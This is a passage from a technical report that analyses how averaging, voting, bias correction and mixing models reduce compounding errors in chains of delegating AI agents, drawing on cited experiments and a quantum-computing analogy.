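Hägele and colleagues tested averaging with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. They averaged the model's probabilities for the answer options in groups of up to 32 samples, and compared ten non-overlapping groups of each size. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias did not change. Theory predicts both results for independent samples from one model, so the test mainly confirms that the predictions hold in practice.

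They consider averaging impractical for agents that act in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again. A brief is easier to average, since software can collect several drafts before any agent acts on one.

An engineer could instead run k complete chains and average their final ceilings. In the additive model, this uses the same amount of compute and reduces noise by the same amount. It also divides the variance of run-level bias, ω², by k, because each chain has its own bias. Averaging within one chain may not do this. If all the agents at a layer read a brief containing the phrase "keep costs tight", the average of their figures still reflects that phrase. But running separate chains doesn't prevent agents from acting on errors before the final ceilings are averaged. For example, an agent that reads an unusually low ceiling might cancel a supplier.

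### Voting on requirements

Voting can reduce random omissions in text, which can't be averaged the way numbers can. Suppose three agents restate a list of 50 requirements, each independently has a 3% chance of dropping any given item, and the next brief keeps every item that at least two of them kept. The chance of losing an item at each layer falls to about 0.26%, so ten layers lose about 1.3 requirements instead of the 13 lost with one agent per layer. Voting helps here because two agents seldom drop the same item.

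A median deals with rare large errors in the same way. If one restatement in 100 moves the ceiling by $30,000, up or down, the standard deviation is $1,732 for the average of three restatements and about $370 for their median.

Majority voting strengthens any bias that most restatements share. GPT-5 added a medium, such as "novel", to up to 98% of its delegated queries about older books. At that rate, a majority of three independent queries would include one 99.9% of the time. If 60% of restatements omit a requirement, a majority of nine independent restatements would omit it 73% of the time.

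*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used voting to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system sampled at least three proposals for each move and continued until one had enough votes. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially. Voting worked because the errors of different samples were sufficiently independent. The puzzle also suited voting because it has one correct move at each step, whereas a brief can have many acceptable wordings.

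### An experiment with chains

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) compares a plain chain with two arrangements that combine several agents' answers. Agents running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, updated a record in 12 steps by fixed rules. The record held a number, a letter and a level from 1 to 9. Each agent saw the rules and the current record but not the earlier steps.

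In the plain chain, one agent made each update. In the star, four agents proposed each update and a judge agent decided the result. In the mesh, four agents read each other's proposals, revised their own and voted. Parks and Alharthi ran 100 trials of each arrangement and added up the distance between the record's number and its correct value over the 12 steps.

| Arrangement | Average summed error | Standard deviation across trials | Chain's error relative to this one |
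|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2,094 | 843 | 1.00 |
| Star | 1,184 | 952 | 1.77 |
| Mesh | 1,241 | 950 | 1.69 |

In principle, the rate at which the summed error grows with chain length could separate bias from noise. With noise alone, the typical error at step t is proportional to √t, so the total over d steps is proportional to d^1.5. With bias alone, the error at step t is proportional to t, so the total is proportional to d². Doubling a chain from 12 to 24 steps would therefore multiply the total by about 2.8 under noise and by 4 under bias. But Parks and Alharthi ran only 12-step chains and plotted the error at each step without estimating its growth rate, so their experiment can't separate bias from noise in this way.

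Averaging four answers with independent errors should halve the total error if it is all noise (a ratio of 2) and leave it unchanged if it is all bias (a ratio of 1). The observed ratios of 1.77 and 1.69 are much closer to 2, which suggests that most of the error was noise. Given the spread between trials, the star's ratio is compatible with 2, and the mesh's is barely compatible.

Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same step. If their errors at each step have a correlation of ρ, Parks and Alharthi show that

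variance of the average = σ²(1 + (k−1)ρ)/k.

Adding more agents can't bring the variance below ρσ². Solving the paper's formula using the star's ratio gives a ρ of about 0.09, although the paper reports 0.06. The trials vary so much that any value from zero to nearly 0.3 would fit. In this model, the shared errors average zero and change from step to step, so they still accumulate with the square root of depth.

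The experiment tested more than averaging, because the judge's instructions allowed it to calculate its own answer. It may therefore have corrected mistakes that all four proposals shared. The theory also assumes that errors don't grow from step to step, but one of the rules multiplies the number by 1.25, which enlarges any existing error by a quarter. The chain's total error of 2,094 averages about 175 per step, even though the rules normally keep the correct number below about 120, so some errors probably did grow.

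The agents were also doing calculations rather than restating a task. The result is reasonable evidence that combining answers reduces random mistakes in a chain, but it provides little evidence about which way briefs drift.

### Correcting a known bias

An engineer who has an estimate of b can have software subtract it from the ceiling at every layer. The difference between the true bias and the estimate remains, and it still accumulates in proportion to depth. The table shows the result in the spending example after 25 layers.

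| Estimated bias per layer | Bias left per layer | Accumulated bias | Typical error | New crossover depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −$1,000 | −$25,000 | $29,155 | 9 |
| −$800 | −$200 | −$5,000 | $15,811 | 225 |
| −$1,000 | $0 | $0 | $15,000 | None |
| −$1,500 | +$500 | +$12,500 | $19,526 | 36 |
| −$2,500 | +$1,500 | +$37,500 | $40,389 | 4 |

Correcting for bias helps considerably even when the estimate of the bias is rough. The correction increases the error only if the estimate has the wrong sign or is more than twice the true bias.

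If the engineer estimates the bias from n independent test handoffs, the estimate has a standard error of σ/√n, so the squared bias left after correction is σ²/n on average. The crossover depth is σ² divided by the squared bias, so it becomes n. In the example, the 71 handoffs that were enough to detect the bias would move the crossover from layer 9 to about layer 71 and reduce the typical error at depth 25 to about $17,400. Also averaging nine restatements at each layer would reduce that error to about $10,200. With fewer than nine test handoffs, the correction would increase the error on average.

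Correcting each layer is safer than making one large correction at the end. Suppose the retention factor is 0.8, so the accumulated bias levels off at about $5,000. An engineer who assumed the additive model and added back $25,000 after 25 layers would leave the ceiling about $20,000 too high. Adding $1,000 at each layer would remove the bias in either model. If agents don't need to reword a figure, software can copy it from brief to brief, and no correction is necessary.

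Nobody appears to have tested bias correction in a delegation chain, but researchers often use it when language models forecast events. These models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. *Platt scaling* can correct this by fitting a curve to past forecasts and their outcomes, then using it to adjust new forecasts. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) compares this method with averaging. The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

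| Model | Single forecast | Average of several forecasts | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.143 (3 forecasts) | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 | 0.151 (10 forecasts) | 0.139 |

The correction helped both models at least three times as much as averaging did. If three forecasts removed two thirds of Claude's variance, an unlimited number would have improved its score only to about 0.14. Most of the error these methods could remove was therefore systematic. The two methods can also be combined. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the best correction tested was to average several forecasts and then apply Platt scaling to the average.

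A correction borrowed from another system can fail. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests a fixed adjustment from earlier work that moves probabilities away from 50%, for example from 70% to about 81%. The adjustment worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 and made forecasts for an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%, less consistent with each other. The original forecasts were evidently less underconfident than the adjustment was meant to correct for.

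A single correction may also be wrong for some tasks even if it is right on average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Its method fits a shared correction and then a separate offset for each source, with a penalty that keeps the offsets small. An engineer could similarly estimate one correction for conference budgets and another for construction budgets. This would reduce task-level bias, but she would need enough test runs for each kind of budget.

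### Mixing models

If the models in a chain have different biases, we can split each model's bias into a common part, g, and a part of its own. The models' own parts average zero, with a standard deviation of η (eta). If software picks a model at random for each layer, these differences act as extra noise, so

mean squared error = d²g² + d(σ² + η²).

Only the common part still grows in proportion to depth.

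Suppose four models have biases of −$2,500, −$1,500, −$500 and +$500 per layer, each with noise of $3,000. The common part is −$1,000, and η is about $1,118. After 25 layers, a randomly mixed chain has a typical error of about $29,700. If the engineer picked one of the four at random and used it throughout, her typical error would be about $40,400, but with either of the two least biased models it would be only $19,526. Mixing is therefore most useful when she doesn't know the models' biases, since otherwise she could choose the best model or correct each one separately.

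Quantum computing has a precedent for turning bias into noise. A quantum computer runs a program as a series of operations, called gates, on qubits, its units of information. A miscalibrated gate might rotate a qubit slightly too far every time. Physicists call this a *coherent* error, and it can make the average error rate grow with the square of the program's length. Random errors make it grow only in proportion to length. This is the same difference as between d²b² and dσ².

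In *Noise tailoring for scalable quantum computation via randomized compiling*, Wallman and Emerson (2015) proposed a way to convert coherent errors into random ones. Their method inserts randomly chosen gates before each difficult operation and adds gates afterwards that undo their effect, so the program computes the same result. It then merges the extra gates with simple ones already in the program, so the total number of gates doesn't increase. A fixed error then pushes the computation in a different direction each time. They prove that the errors, averaged over the random choices, behave like random noise.

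Even a small coherent error can matter. In one case, it supplies only 17% of the average error rate but makes the worst-case error about 100 times as large as that rate. *Randomized compiling for scalable quantum computing on a noisy superconducting quantum processor* (2020) demonstrated significant gains from randomized compiling on real hardware, including for random programs of varying length.

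Randomized compiling turns the whole coherent error into random noise because physicists know exactly which gates reverse the error's direction. Mixing models randomizes only the part of the bias that differs between them. A closer equivalent for agents would be to word the same limit differently from one brief to the next. One brief might allow the client's agents to spend up to $100,000 of a $250,000 fund, and the next might require them to leave at least $150,000 unspent. An agent that rounds every number down would lower the spending limit in the first case and raise it in the second. But a cautious agent would presumably leave more money unspent under either wording, so changing the wording would not randomize its bias.

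### How much bias models share

Mixing different models helps less when they share more of their errors, and models' errors on factual questions and forecasts overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if both are accurate overall. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

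*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated errors, averaging the three models' forecasts would remove only about 15% of the error variance. Some of the correlation comes from chance in the outcomes rather than shared bias. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 60% chance and it happens, both miss by 40 percentage points.

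In these tests, the models answered the same questions separately, whereas in a chain each model reads another's output. But if different models are biased in the same direction on a task, that shared bias is part of g for the task and would accumulate linearly in a mixed chain. Models from different developers therefore do not necessarily make independent errors.

Direct evidence on chains that mix models is scarce. *Agent Drift* reports that systems combining several models were slightly more stable than systems using one, but all 847 of its workflows were simulated. Its estimate that showing agents examples of their early behaviour reduces drift by 70% also comes from simulation.

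Perez and colleagues ran chains that mixed Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B in their telephone game. The fixed point of a mixed chain was often, but not always, between those of the two single-model chains. If both models followed the retention model, with retention between 0 and 1, it would always be between them. For example, suppose one model pulls the ceiling toward $95,000 with a retention factor of 0.8, and another pulls it toward $105,000 with a retention factor of 0.9. A chain that alternates between them would settle at about $98,000, closer to the fixed point of the model with the stronger pull.

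The exceptions might come from errors in estimating the fixed points, or from models treating another model's text differently from their own. If models do treat it differently, an engineer couldn't predict where a mixed chain would settle by testing each model alone, and would have to test the mixed chain.
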